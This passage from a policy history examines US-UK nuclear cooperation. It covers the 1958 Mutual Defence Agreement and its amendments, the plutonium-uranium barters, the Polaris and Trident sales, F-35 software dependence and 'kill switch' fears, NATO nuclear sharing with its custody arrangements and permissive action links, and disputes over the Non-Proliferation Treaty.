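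**Secrecy and onward transfer.** After Fuchs, American officials had good reason to worry about British security. Each country must protect shared secrets at least to the standards in force when the agreement began, and the supplier may specify which categories of people can see them. Under Article VII, Britain may not pass American information, material or equipment to a third country without permission, though it may discuss information with a country that Washington has said already has it. The rule probably restricts Britain more than its wording suggests, because once American ideas had gone into British designs, Britain would have found it hard to share even its own work with anyone else.

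The original agreement had no end date, and both governments had to consent to end it as a whole. Either could leave Article II, which covered information, after ten years or at the end of any later five-year term, with a year's notice. The United States therefore could not formally end the exchange of information before 1968 without British consent, but this was a weak guarantee because it could decide what was "necessary".

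The 1958 agreement did not provide for the transfer of weapon parts or of nuclear material for weapons. The first amendment, in 1959, added these transfers in a new article, III bis. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (2024), a compilation of the agreement as amended, gives the article's present wording. The United States "shall transfer" non-nuclear weapon parts, nuclear material for weapons and reactors, and enriched uranium to Britain, and Britain must send material and equipment to the United States. But both obligations apply only in quantities, at times and on terms "as may be agreed", so neither government has to deliver anything until it accepts a particular order.

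Article III bis also requires the recipient to use the material for the purpose for which it was supplied. Because a batch of metal cannot be traced once it has been melted down with another, a recipient that mixes the material with its own may use the mixture for other purposes, provided it keeps an equal amount for the original purpose.

### The first meetings and the Mark 28

Weapon designers from the two countries met in Washington on August 25, three weeks after the agreement came into force. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Quarterly Progress Report to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1958), the Americans handed over a written report on the weapons they were producing or about to produce, giving the size, weight, yield, safety mechanisms and amount of nuclear material for each. The British gave similar information about their own weapons, then described two small fission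 devices that the Commission called "rather sophisticated", one of which had already been tested.

The second meeting, held in Albuquerque from September 15 to 17, went further. The Americans provided blueprints, material specifications and experimental data for several warheads. These included the Mark 28, a thermonuclear bomb just entering the American stockpile, and the XW-47, under development for the Polaris missile. The British offered designs including those of a high-yield fission bomb already in service and a 2,200-pound thermonuclear bomb.

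After the two meetings the Commission judged that Britain's two-stage thermonuclear devices matched American knowledge of about 1954–55, which put Britain three or four years behind. It did not want to adopt any British weapon whole, but it was interested in particular British developments, including work on high explosives and on an external source of neutrons for starting the chain reaction. The Commission had reason to report favorably, since it had just given away some of its best designs and was writing to the committee that had allowed it to do so. Still, it then arranged more exchanges, which supports its claim to have learned something. Two scientists from Los Alamos watched a large British test at Christmas Island in September, and the Americans invited British observers to Nevada in October.

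Britain gained more from the exchange. It adopted the American Mark 28 warhead and called its own version Red Snow. The Ordnance Board, which ruled on the safety of British munitions, did not approve the American design as it stood, so British engineers adapted it, and Britain manufactured the warheads itself. Red Snow armed the Yellow Sun Mark 2 free-fall bomb and the Blue Steel missile, both of which the Royal Air Force carried in the 1960s.

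A proven design was especially valuable at the time because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped nuclear testing in the autumn of 1958, and the pause lasted until 1961. During those years, Britain would have had to perfect a light thermonuclear warhead of its own without testing it.

### Plutonium for uranium and tritium

Britain's reactors at Calder Hall and Chapelcross made plutonium, but highly enriched uranium was expensive for a country with one small enrichment plant. The United States had large enrichment plants and could use more plutonium, so the two countries traded. The British government kept the quantities secret for decades. In 1984 Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher would not tell Parliament what share of the plutonium had come from civil reactors, because the answer might help someone calculate how much uranium Britain had received (Hansard, 1984).

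The US Department of Energy published the amount of plutonium in 1996 and details of the exchanges in 1997, with British support. The UK Government's *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, a Ministry of Defence history published in 2000, confirms the totals. Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent 5.37 tonnes of plutonium and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium. The deliveries came in three batches:

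| Exchange | Plutonium sent (tonnes) | Reactors that made it | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barter A | 0.5 | Military | 1960 to 1969 |
| Barter B | 4.1 | Military and civil | 1964 to 1969 |
| Barter C | 0.8 | Military | 1975 to 1979 |

In March 1999, Britain's military stock of plutonium at its weapons establishment and in service totalled 3.51 tonnes, less than it had sent to America.

Some of the plutonium in Barter B came from British civil power stations, and the 1958 agreement in principle allowed the Americans to use it in bombs. In 1964 the United States promised not to do so. American civilian programs used British plutonium for reactor research and to make californium, a radioactive element, while some of the plutonium from Barter C went into American weapons. The UK Government thought it "extremely unlikely" that any civil plutonium had gone to the United States before the 1964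 promise. It also admitted that nobody could trace the atoms, because the same plant at Sellafield reprocessed civil and military fuel. The promise therefore relies on accounting records to separate civil from military plutonium, as the agreement does for mixed material in general.

Both sides probably still have much of the plutonium and uranium they received, though reactors have used some of it. Little of the tritium is left, because even a 1979 delivery would have decayed to about 7 percent by 2026. The American uranium probably allowed Britain to stop making its own, since the enrichment plant at Capenhurst produced highly enriched uranium only until 1962.

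Other deliveries took place outside the barter. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* estimates that Britain received about 13 tons of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium from the United States, well above the 7.5 tonnes in the government's account. Britain presumably bought the rest. The government told Parliament that it had made no formal exchanges of plutonium for highly enriched uranium between 1980 and 2001 (Hansard, 2001), but material continued to move. British military aircraft flew defense nuclear material between the two countries 23 times in five years, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ongoing transfers of weapon materials between the United States and the United Kingdom* (2016). The Ministry of Defence wouldn't disclose the cargo, which the panel thinks was most likely American uranium.

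### Renewal every ten years, until 2024

The two governments have amended the agreement ten times. Several of these amendments, including those of 2004 and 2014, did little more than extend Article III bis for another decade. The Acronym Institute's *Amendment to the 1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2004) contains documents giving both governments' reasons for the 2004 amendment. The British government told Parliament that without the agreement the United States could not share nuclear technology with Britain or transfer materials to it, and that British warhead research relied on American data and test facilities. President Bush told Congress that Britain had committed its nuclear forces to NATO and that helping it keep a credible force was in the American interest.

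The 2024 amendment removed the expiry date, so Article III bis no longer needs renewal. It also made some of the naval provisions reciprocal, according to the US Department of Energy. The original text provided for one American plant to go to Britain, whereas either country may now sell naval reactors, parts and fuel to the other.

Either government can now end the exchange of information at any time on a year's notice, rather than only at the end of a term as in 1958, according to a compilation by the International Panel on Fissile Materials. Both must still consent to end the whole agreement, and their duties to protect what they have received would continue afterward. Congress and Parliament will also have to arrange their own debates on the agreement, because it no longer comes up for renewal every ten years.

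The agreement's formal duration has never guaranteed a steady flow of information. In 1987 British officials wrote a memo for the defense secretary on how easily the United States could withdraw its help. They concluded that the exchange of information was "very much dependent on a US assessment of UK credibility", according to the Nonpro Archive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation*. As an example, they said the Americans had withdrawn support from everything except basic technology between 1963 and 1971, when Britain had stopped testing. That period seems too long, because Britain tested devices in Nevada in 1964 and 1965. But the account fits Article II. If American officials saw little British work to improve, they could decide that little information was "necessary" without breaking the agreement.

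The Nonpro Archive argues that politics now matters more than technical merit, and suggests that the Biden administration may have wanted to protect the relationship from a second Trump presidency. The timing fits this explanation, but the old provisions were due to expire at the end of 2024 anyway.

### Does the law reward states for building a bomb?

The United States can help allies that have already built nuclear weapons to build better ones, but it gives no such help to allies that have refrained. This appears to reward proliferation. Britain's leaders hoped that their own nuclear tests would restore cooperation with the United States, and after 1958 any other ally could see that the tests had worked.

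The test makes more sense as a way to limit damage. A weapon design can turn a state without nuclear weapons into a nuclear power, but it only improves the arsenal of a state that already has them. An experienced partner can also offer something in return, as the British did in Albuquerque. Letting the president share designs with any close ally would have spread nuclear weapons much faster. Congress could have refused to share with anyone, but Britain had already shown that it would keep building bombs under such a law.

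France provides the best evidence on how the incentive worked. It exploded its first two devices in February and April 1960. Ten days after the second, a French official asked John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, whether the tests made France eligible for American help. McCone replied that the statute and the Joint Committee's report ruled that out, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Despatch From the Embassy in France to the Department of State* (1960). The French clearly had this help in mind, though they had their own reasons for wanting a bomb. McCone's answer meant that a country would have to build most of a weapons industry before it could get any help with one, and by then it would need the help much less.

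The incentive has also shrunk since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. If an American ally built a bomb today, it might satisfy the 1958 test, but it would have missed the treaty's 1967 cutoff, so the United States still could not give it a design. The objection was serious in the 1960s, but it has little force for a government deciding now whether to build a bomb.

### The charge under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

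Critics have also argued that the agreement violates the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When the 2004 renewal came before Parliament, the Labour MP Llew Smith argued in a motion that the agreement undermined Article I, which bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring their weapons, even indirectly. The motion, reprinted by the Acronym Institute, also cited a committee of the treaty's 1995 review conference. The committee had noted that countries differed in how they interpreted nuclear-weapon states' obligations to one another, and that this might have led to transfers against the spirit of the article.

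The British government told Parliament that the collaboration was consistent with Britain's legal obligations, but did not argue the point in detail. Most of the argument can be found in the wording of the two texts. The agreement rules out handing over finished weapons, and the treaty's separate ban on assistance does not cover help to Britain because Britain is a nuclear-weapon state.

The government has the stronger argument on Article I. Smith's side can reply that the word "indirectly" must have some effect. The United States may send Britain the design of a warhead, its non-nuclear parts and the uranium to put in it, leaving Britain to make the nuclear components and assemble the weapon. That is uncomfortably close to sending the warhead. But if "indirectly" covered designs and parts, the treaty would hardly have needed a separate ban on assistance, and its drafters would have had no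 reason to limit that ban to assistance for states without nuclear weapons.

The agreement is harder to reconcile with Article VI of the treaty, which commits both governments to pursue negotiations in good faith on nuclear disarmament. Bush told Congress that the 2004 renewal was meant to help Britain maintain a credible nuclear force, and an agreement with no expiry date makes that purpose look permanent. A breach would be difficult to prove, because Article VI sets no deadline and does not forbid a state to maintain its weapons while it negotiates. Other members of the treaty can more easily complain that the two countries have planned much further ahead for keeping their weapons than for disarming.

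## Owning a system the supplier must sustain: Polaris, Trident and the F-35

The 1958 agreement improved Britain's warheads but gave it no missile to carry them. Britain bought missiles from the United States under a separate 1963 agreement, and it still needs American help to keep its missiles working. Successive British governments have nevertheless called the force independent, which is true in the sense that only the prime minister can authorize its use.

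A state can have operational independence, meaning it can use a system without the supplier's permission, and still be unable to design the system, carry out major repairs or get replacements from anyone else. Jamie Kwong of the Carnegie Endowment makes this distinction in Defense One's *Don't abandon the US-UK nuclear relationship* (2026). Britain depends on the United States technically, but its prime minister has operational independence over the weapons. In the long run, that independence depends on American technical support, because Britain can't fire missiles that no longer work.

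When Britain joined the project to build the F-35 fighter, its ministers asked for "operational sovereignty". The defense ministry took this to include maintaining, repairing and upgrading the aircraft and certifying it as safe to fly, according to The Engineer's *Sovereignty assured*. Britain's nuclear missiles would not meet that standard, because they go back to the United States for maintenance.

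### From Skybolt to Nassau

Britain spent about £60 million trying to build its own missile, Blue Streak. In December 1962, Harold Macmillan told President Kennedy that he had given it up because Britain was small and crowded, according to a meeting record in the National Security Archive. The missiles would have stood near towns, where people could watch them and protesters could reach them. Macmillan also said he had told Eisenhower that Britain would drop Blue Streak if it could get something else.

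Eisenhower wanted a base for American submarines at Holy Loch in Scotland in return for Skybolt, an American missile that bombers would launch in flight. Macmillan told Kennedy that he was relying on a "gentlemen's understanding" about Skybolt rather than on the terms of the purchase agreement. TIME's *Foreign Relations Beyond Skybolt* reports that the United States had promised at least 100 of the missiles and that Britain had built many of its defense plans around them.

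By late 1962 the Kennedy administration had all but decided to cancel the Skybolt missile. On December 10 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told the president that he would offer London three alternatives. One was for Britain to pay the rest of the development cost itself, as recorded in the White House's *Last conversation with the President before NATO meeting of December 1962* (1962). McNamara presented the cancellation as a technical decision about an American weapon, and there is little sign that he meant to put pressure on Britain. But the cancellation would have left Britain without the missile it was counting on. An ally that buys a weapon still in development runs this risk even when relations are good.

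Kennedy and Macmillan met at Nassau in the Bahamas from December 18 to 21 and settled on Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. Britain would build the submarines and warheads. It would also assign the force to NATO and use it to defend the alliance, except where the British government decided that "supreme national interests are at stake" (*Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, The American Presidency Project).

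The exception matters more than the rule because only the British government decides when it applies. The US government could describe the sale as a contribution to NATO, while Macmillan could tell voters that Britain had kept its own deterrent.

### The sales agreement

The two governments turned the Nassau statement into a contract four months later. The UK government's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963) covered missiles without warheads and the equipment for launching, aiming and navigation. It also required the United States to supply enough spare parts to keep the equipment running, and the blueprints and manuals Britain needed to operate and maintain it. Where necessary, the United States would provide documents that let Britain make parts for repairs. The agreement excluded information on the reactors of American submarines, which the 1958 agreement covered.

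Britain got the same missiles as the US Navy, built to the same specifications and quality standards. It paid the normal contract price, plus 5 percent of that price towards American research and development. In return, it agreed that only British officials, citizens and firms working on the program may have access to the missiles or the documents without American consent.

The agreement does not require Britain to ask the United States before firing the missiles. It also has no termination clause and gives the United States no right to demand the missiles back, unlike the law that now governs submarine reactors for Australia.

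Britain later used the same agreement to buy Trident, the successor to Polaris. In March 1982 the United States agreed to supply the Trident II missile on broadly the same terms as in 1963, except that Britain would contribute a fixed $116 million to research and development instead of a percentage, according to a letter in the Reagan Library (1982). The two governments signed the formal extension in October 1982, and its text appears in the UK government's *Exchange of Notes* (1983).

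In the 1987 memo on American help, reproduced in Stewart's *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987* (2024), British officials thought the American obligations on missiles were "as tight as the UK could reasonably expect" and better than the usual terms for American arms sales. But they warned that there was no guarantee if an American administration came to believe the arrangement harmed its own interests.

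### Which parts are British

Britain has four Vanguard-class submarines and always keeps one at sea. Chatham House's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) and The Economist (2026) describe how Britain and the United States divide the work. *Britain’s Nuclear Subservience*, a critical essay by the physicist Norman Dombey, adds details of the warhead.

| Part of the system | Source | Details |
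|---|---|---|
| Decision to fire | British | The prime minister needs no outside input |
| Submarines and their base | British | Faslane in Scotland is the base, and new Dreadnought-class boats are under construction in Cumbria |
| Warhead | British-built | Dombey calls the current model, Holbrook, a close relative of the American W76 |
| Aeroshell, the casing that protects the warhead on its way down | American | Britain buys it |
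| Tritium | American | Britain relies on American supplies |
| Missile | American | Lockheed Martin makes and maintains it |
| Stock of missiles | Shared | Britain collects missiles from a common pool at Kings Bay, Georgia |
| Test flights | Joint | American test equipment caused a British failure in 2024, according to The Economist |

Writers disagree about whether Britain owns its missiles. The Economist says it leases them, Dombey says it rents them, and Chatham House says it bought them. The 1963 agreement is plainly a sale. "Lease" probably describes the pool arrangement, in which Britain draws whichever missiles are ready and returns them for servicing.

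Britain partly chose this dependence. The 1963 agreement provided for British maintenance, and Britain could have built its own version of Kings Bay, though a former official told The Economist that this would be "an extraordinarily expensive thing to do".

Britain's next warhead will continue the pattern. In October 2025 the Ministry of Defence confirmed that work was progressing on Astraea, which it calls a sovereign warhead (West, 2025, *UK confirms new Astraea nuclear warhead progressing*). *英国持续推进核力量建设* (郭, 2026), an article in China's military newspaper, reports that Astraea will share a re-entry body, the shell around the warhead, with the new American W93, and that British experiments for it rely on an American test site. The newspaper has an interest in making Britain look dependent, but these details fit the existing arrangement, in which Britain buys American aeroshells.

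Dombey goes further and says that Britain has agreed to buy the W93 itself. That can't be literally true, because the United States is not allowed to hand over a finished warhead. He is more persuasive on timing. The US Navy wants a new warhead in the mid-2030s, and he sees no good reason for Britain to replace its own except that the Americans are replacing theirs. If he is right, the American schedule will determine when Britain builds its new warhead.

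### If American support ended tomorrow

**After a day,** very little would change. A submarine would be on patrol with its missiles aboard, and the prime minister could still order it to fire. Britain would lose access to any missiles then at Kings Bay, but it would keep the missiles it already held.

Experts disagree about whether the British nuclear force could last more than a year without American support. BASIC's *The Trident Commission* (2014) presents the final report of a three-year inquiry into whether Britain should remain a nuclear power. The commission thought that if the United States withdrew its cooperation completely, the force would probably have "a life expectancy measured in months rather than years", as quoted in a news story archived by News Sniffer. UK Defence Journal's *What is Operational Independence, and Why is Trident Considered Operationally Independent* estimates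 "several years, perhaps a decade or more", because Britain has its own stockpiles, spare parts and trained staff.

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing how many spares Britain holds. The physical limits suggest some capability would survive the first year. About 5 percent of tritium decays in that time. Missiles go back for scheduled maintenance every few years, so some would fall due within months, but an overdue missile is less reliable rather than useless. The commission's estimate seems more plausible for the continuous patrol, which needs a steady supply of serviced missiles, than for the ability to fire any missiles.

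**After ten years,** the submarines might still sail, but Britain would probably need another missile and a new source of tritium. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *UK urged to prepare for Donald Trump halting Trident partnership* (2025) said Britain could eventually replace the American equipment, but at an "excruciating" cost. The journalist Rachel Sylvester, cited in The Wire's *Trump Factor Rekindles Debate Over Britain’s Dependence on US Nuclear Missiles*, argues that a purely British missile would take decades. Chatham House thinks French missiles, which would make Britain dependent on France instead, might be quicker if they could be made to work in British submarines.

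The optimists and pessimists therefore disagree mainly about how much time Britain would have. Even the longer estimate would be a tight schedule for designing and building a new missile. Some analysts want Britain to start earlier on an alternative. In *The UK's return to 'the sub-strategic nuclear game'* (2026), for example, Bowen argues for a second nuclear system under purely British control.

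### The F-35's source code

The F-35, originally called the Joint Strike Fighter, is a stealthy combat aircraft that the United States developed with money from eight other countries. Britain was the only top-tier partner. It planned to buy up to 150 jets for its new aircraft carriers, and the British company BAE Systems became the largest subcontractor.

Much of what the F-35 can do depends on its software. The United States refused to share the source code, which is needed to modify that software. A country without the code can fly the jet but must ask someone else to change important functions. The Washington Times (2006) reported that some in Britain also feared the Americans could have the jets "switched off" without warning.

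In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the British minister for defense procurement, went to Washington and threatened to cancel Britain's F-35 order. Australian officials joined him in telling Congress that they would not sign up for the next phase of the program without the technology to operate and sustain their aircraft, according to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*.

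President Bush and Tony Blair announced a settlement on May 26. Britain would be able to "operate, upgrade, employ, and maintain" the jet and keep operational sovereignty over it, according to the White House's *Joint Statement by President Bush and Prime Minister Blair* (2006). The statement didn't mention source code and left the details for later. The argument continued until December, when a committee of the House of Commons told the government to prepare a "plan B" if it had no firm assurances by the end of the year. Drayson signed on December 12, saying he had received the assurances he needed.

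Three years later an American program official, Jon Schreiber, told Reuters that no partner would get the source code. "That includes everybody," he said, as quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* (2009). The United States would set up a facility to modify the software and send out upgrades.

Defense Industry Daily reported this as possible backtracking on the 2006 deal. That charge is only partly fair. Bush had promised Britain an ability, and the British ministry replied in 2009 that it had the data it needed "at this stage of the programme". But the ministry's own definition of operational sovereignty included upgrading the aircraft, and Britain does not fully control its upgrades if it has to wait for an American facility to change the software.

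The refusal stands out because the two countries share so much else. *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (Moore, Young, Ito and colleagues, 2010) cites an estimate that the United States approved 99.8 percent of licenses for defense trade with Britain, covering some 8,500 items worth $14 billion. It also reports that other partners were likely to ask what they could expect if the United States treated its closest ally this way.

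### The "kill switch"

Fear of a remote shut-off returned in March 2025, after President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine and intelligence sharing with Ukraine. European newspapers asked whether Washington could disable the F-35s it had sold to allies. By then Britain was one of many operators, and that June it announced it would also buy F-35As for NATO's nuclear role.

The Pentagon's F-35 office answered, "There is no kill switch," as reported in Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*. The Swiss government said that nobody could block its jets from outside, and the Belgian chief of defense said he had no indication that this was possible. These denials are not conclusive, because the seller has an obvious interest in making them and buyers without the source code would find them hard to check. Still, a hidden switch would badly damage American arms sales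 if it were discovered, and TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* found no evidence of one.

The same article explains why Washington would hardly need it. An F-35 fleet depends on American support in several ways:

- **Spare parts.** Many electronic components come in sealed boxes that operators must send to designated facilities for repair.
- **The logistics network.** Cloud-based systems called ALIS and ODIN manage maintenance and parts and load information onto the jet before a mission.
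- **Mission data.** Files describing enemy radars and air defenses help the pilot choose a route on which the aircraft is hard to detect. An American center in the United States prepares them for most foreign customers, who pay its full costs but may not run independent tests outside the country.

A jet cut off from this support could still take off, but it would become easier to shoot down as its mission data went out of date, and the existing shortage of parts would get worse. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that F-35s could fly at least one of their missions 67 percent of the time in 2021 but only 44 percent in 2025. A fleet that struggles with full support would presumably decline quickly without it, and probably faster than Trident, whose submarines can operate alone for months.

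Israel negotiated an exception that lets it run its F-35s outside the American network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, although it still needs parts from abroad. How much a buyer depends on the supplier is therefore a matter of policy as well as engineering. Britain did not get the same terms, even though it paid for part of the jet's development.

Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at RUSI, accepts that the dependence is real but thinks critics of the F-35 focus on the wrong problem. He argues that buying a different aircraft would not make a country independent if it also relies on the United States for targeting, satellite communications and munitions. His argument is strong for Britain, which he estimated would need a decade and vast investment to create a credible force without the F-35.

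Some buyers hesitated anyway. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, began reviewing his country's order, and Portugal's defense minister also voiced doubts, according to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch*. Canada had committed to only 16 of a planned 88 aircraft, National Security Journal reported. By September 2026 the worry had spread to American AI in the British armed forces, which Tinline (2026) discusses in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*.

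### Does dependence help the ally or the supplier?

A supplier that controls parts and updates can risk selling a more capable weapon, because it keeps some influence if the buyer changes sides. Turkey is the clearest example. The United States expelled it from the F-35 program in 2019, mainly for buying Russian air defense missiles, and withheld jets that Turkey had already paid for. Without this control, Washington might have sold the F-35 to fewer countries. But this is hard to prove. Israel got the jet with much looser controls, and in 1958 the United States gave Britain warhead designs that it could never take back.

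Dependence can also give the supplier reasons to keep supporting the system. Kwong points out that Britain pays billions of dollars towards Trident and that its scientists check the work of American weapons laboratories. Russia must also consider that a second government could decide to use nuclear weapons. If Washington ended the relationship, Britain might close bases that American forces use, including Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. For the F-35, the retired British air marshal Greg Bagwell notes that BAE Systems earned 42 percent of its revenue in the United States in 2023 and 26 percent in Britain.

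British officials were less confident of Britain's importance in 1987. Their memo described British technical help as useful but found no single contribution that Britain could have bargained with. Britain had recently lent the United States some tritium, but the amount was tiny compared with American needs.

Washington has used its position as supplier to bargain. It obtained the base at Holy Loch when Britain wanted Skybolt. In the 1970s the Nixon administration linked help with improving Polaris to wider access to Diego Garcia, and American negotiators raised the island again during the Trident talks, according to the National Security Archive.

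In each of these cases Britain was asking for a new or improved system. Turkey, too, lost jets it had not yet received. A supplier has the most leverage before delivery, when it can refuse without disrupting a system already in use. Cutting off support for a system in service would take longer to have an effect, and every other customer would notice. Britain may therefore be most exposed when it next has to replace its missiles, rather than in a crisis when it wants to fire them.

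## Hosting weapons that remain in American custody: NATO nuclear sharing

Under NATO nuclear sharing, Belgian, German, Italian and Dutch pilots train to drop American nuclear bombs stored at air bases in their own countries. American personnel keep custody of the bombs, and only the US president can release them. Britain, by contrast, can fire its American-made missiles without US permission.

### Custody and the other roles

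US Air Force personnel normally have custody (physical and legal control) of the bombs in Europe, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, an annual estimate of the American arsenal by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026).

An ally without custody of the bombs can host them, own the aircraft that would carry them, have a say over their use, or help plan for it. Few allies do all of these. Turkey hosts bombs at Incirlik but doesn't let the United States base aircraft there permanently, so in a crisis American jets would have to fly in to collect them. Greece has a reserve squadron with a contingency nuclear role but hosts no bombs. Other members can join planning through the Nuclear Planning Group, a NATO committee that first met on April 6, 1967, according to *Europe, France and nuclear deterrence*.

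An ally's say over whether the weapons are used is harder to define. A host government can refuse to let its own pilots take off and can object if American pilots want to use its base. This gives it a practical veto over strikes from its territory, but it cannot order one.

### From the 1957 decision to a loaded aircraft

In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, NATO's heads of government decided to set up stocks of nuclear weapons in Europe, under American control, for allied forces to use in a war. Washington then negotiated a separate stockpile agreement with each ally whose forces would have a nuclear role. These agreements were vague about how American control would work. A typical clause only made custody an American responsibility and provided for American personnel in the host country.

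West Germany and Italy raised no objection to hosting the weapons and did not even ask when or how they might be used, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*.

Each ally also needed an agreement to receive information at the 1958 law's lowest level of sharing, which covered how to handle a bomb but not how to make one. These agreements took time. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission sent Italy's to Eisenhower in August 1960, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was still preparing to examine it in March 1961.

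Custody had already caused a long argument inside the US government. After the war, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the whole stockpile, and the military wanted it. Some non-nuclear components went to bases in Britain in August 1950. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, written to Kennedy's national security adviser, reports that in June 1953 Eisenhower authorized the transfer of a matching number of nuclear components to the armed forces. By the time NATO set up its stockpiles, the custodians were therefore soldiers and airmen, who worked every day beside the allied units that wanted the bombs ready.

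The detailed procedure for using a bomb is secret, but the main steps are fairly clear:

1. The allies consult, and the Nuclear Planning Group gives explicit political approval.
2. The US president authorizes the mission. A NATO factsheet of 2022, which Kristensen and colleagues quote, also requires authorization from the British prime minister.
3. American custodians receive the order, take the bomb out of its vault and unlock it.
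4. Ground crews load it onto the allied aircraft, and the ally's own pilot takes off.

Once the aircraft has left the ground, no American has physical control of the bomb.

The first step, approval by a NATO committee, is a political commitment. American law does not require the president to wait for it, and American aircraft could drop American bombs without it. The president could also refuse to release the bombs even if every ally approved. The prime minister's role is puzzling because Britain had no aircraft in the scheme in 2022, but the factsheet may have been covering British weapons as well as American ones.

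### What members of Congress saw in 1960

In November and December 1960, a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in Europe. US law required the weapons to remain in American custody until hostilities began. The subcommittee found allied aircraft on alert with American bombs attached. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who advised the committee, later recalled seeing jets with German markings, loaded with nuclear bombs and guarded by one young American with a carbine.

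Chet Holifield, who became the committee's chairman in 1961, conceded that the United States had "technical custody" of such weapons. But the committee called this custody "fictional" and argued that in practice the United States and its allies possessed and controlled the weapons jointly. It doubted that NATO's alert procedures were legal, and it wanted the government to ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act.

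The armed forces kept bombs so close to allied crews because units near the border might be overrun while waiting for permission to use nuclear weapons. Locking the bombs in a distant depot would have satisfied the law but made them nearly useless for the war NATO was planning to fight.

The subcommittee's report to the president recommended electronic locks, which could reduce the conflict between speed and control. Such a lock, called a permissive action link, uses a code to prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization. A foreign aircraft can be ready to take off with a bomb that remains unusable until someone sends the code.

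American officials disagreed about how much the locks would achieve, according to an account in OpEdNews. One official, Stern, believed they would safeguard both custody and control. Another, Pender, pointed out that a lock could not stop an ally from seizing a bomb, though it "would probably remove the primary motive for seizure". The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the existing arrangements were satisfactory and saw no need for locks.

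Pender's distinction seems right. A lock makes a stolen bomb much harder to explode, but the thief still has the bomb and its nuclear material. The lock also does not protect against an American commander who has the code and uses it too early. It does prevent an allied pilot, or a government in a panic, from being able to use a bomb simply by taking off with it.

The Kennedy administration had meanwhile paused the dispersal of nuclear weapons to allied forces. The *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy, May 1, 1962* (1962) records that officials told Holifield and other senior members of the committee that the president had decided to resume it. When Holifield asked whether the reasons were military or diplomatic, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said both. General Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, wanted forces of his own that could strike Soviet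 targets, although American forces based elsewhere already covered about 90 percent of those targets. Gilpatric also thought it impossible to arm some allied units and not others when the Soviet forces opposite them had nuclear weapons.

One of Kennedy's conditions for resuming was that permissive links get top priority, starting with the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey. He ordered the links for NATO weapons in June 1962, and the project received the highest national priority the following March, according to The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*. The administration asked Congress for $23.3 million to develop and produce the links. The Joint Committee supported the plan but worried that the government might put them in every weapon before it had any experience using them.

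In 1960, American control of the weapons depended on whether a sentry would shoot at an allied crew. The locks made it depend on a code instead, which gave the United States a much better answer to the charge that its custody was fictional.

### The Multilateral Force

Some American officials wanted to go further and let allies own part of a nuclear force. Their plan, the Multilateral Force, grew out of the same Nassau meeting at which Britain obtained Polaris. NATO members would jointly pay for and own a fleet armed with nuclear missiles, with crews from several countries. Early versions of the plan used submarines, and later ones used surface ships.

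The plan addressed a West German problem in particular. Van Hooft (2026), in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, argues that West Germany could not accept complete dependence on the United States, because a war would certainly destroy German territory, and that neither the Soviet Union nor West Germany's European allies would accept a German bomb. A jointly owned fleet would give West Germany a share in nuclear weapons that it could never use alone.

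Washington meant to keep a veto over firing, so the share would have been smaller than it looked. West Germany would have paid for missiles that it could launch only with American agreement, a condition that already applied to the bombs at its air bases. It would have gained part ownership and perhaps a stronger claim to control later.

Moscow objected to that possibility, and for about three years the Multilateral Force was the main obstacle to a non-proliferation treaty. The two sides defined proliferation differently. For the Americans, it meant an increase in the number of states or groups controlling nuclear weapons. Under that definition, a group of allies could receive missiles as long as an existing nuclear power kept its veto, and a future federal Europe could even inherit the British or French arsenal. The Soviet Union wanted to ban transfers of any kind and said the fleet was a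 way to give West Germany access to nuclear weapons.

The allies never agreed on the plan either. France opposed it, Britain was lukewarm, and President Johnson stopped pressing for it at the end of 1964. The Nuclear Planning Group replaced it, offering allies information about American plans and a chance to influence them without transferring anything. Dropping the fleet also made a treaty possible. The first Soviet draft dates from September 1965, and identical American and Soviet drafts followed in August 1967 (Shaker, 2016).

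### Does sharing break the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The dispute is over Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons or control over them, and Article II, which bans non-nuclear-weapon states from receiving either. All five countries that certainly host American bombs belong to the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states.

The allies asked about this before the treaty opened for signature, and the United States gave them written answers dated April 28, 1967, which Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, reprints. The American reasoning has four parts:

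1. The treaty covers bombs and warheads. It does not cover the aircraft and missiles that carry them, so an ally may own a nuclear-capable jet.
2. The treaty does not forbid allies to consult each other or plan together.
3. When American personnel keep a bomb on an allied base, the United States has transferred neither the bomb nor control over it.
4. A transfer would take place only after a decision to go to war, and by then the treaty would no longer apply.

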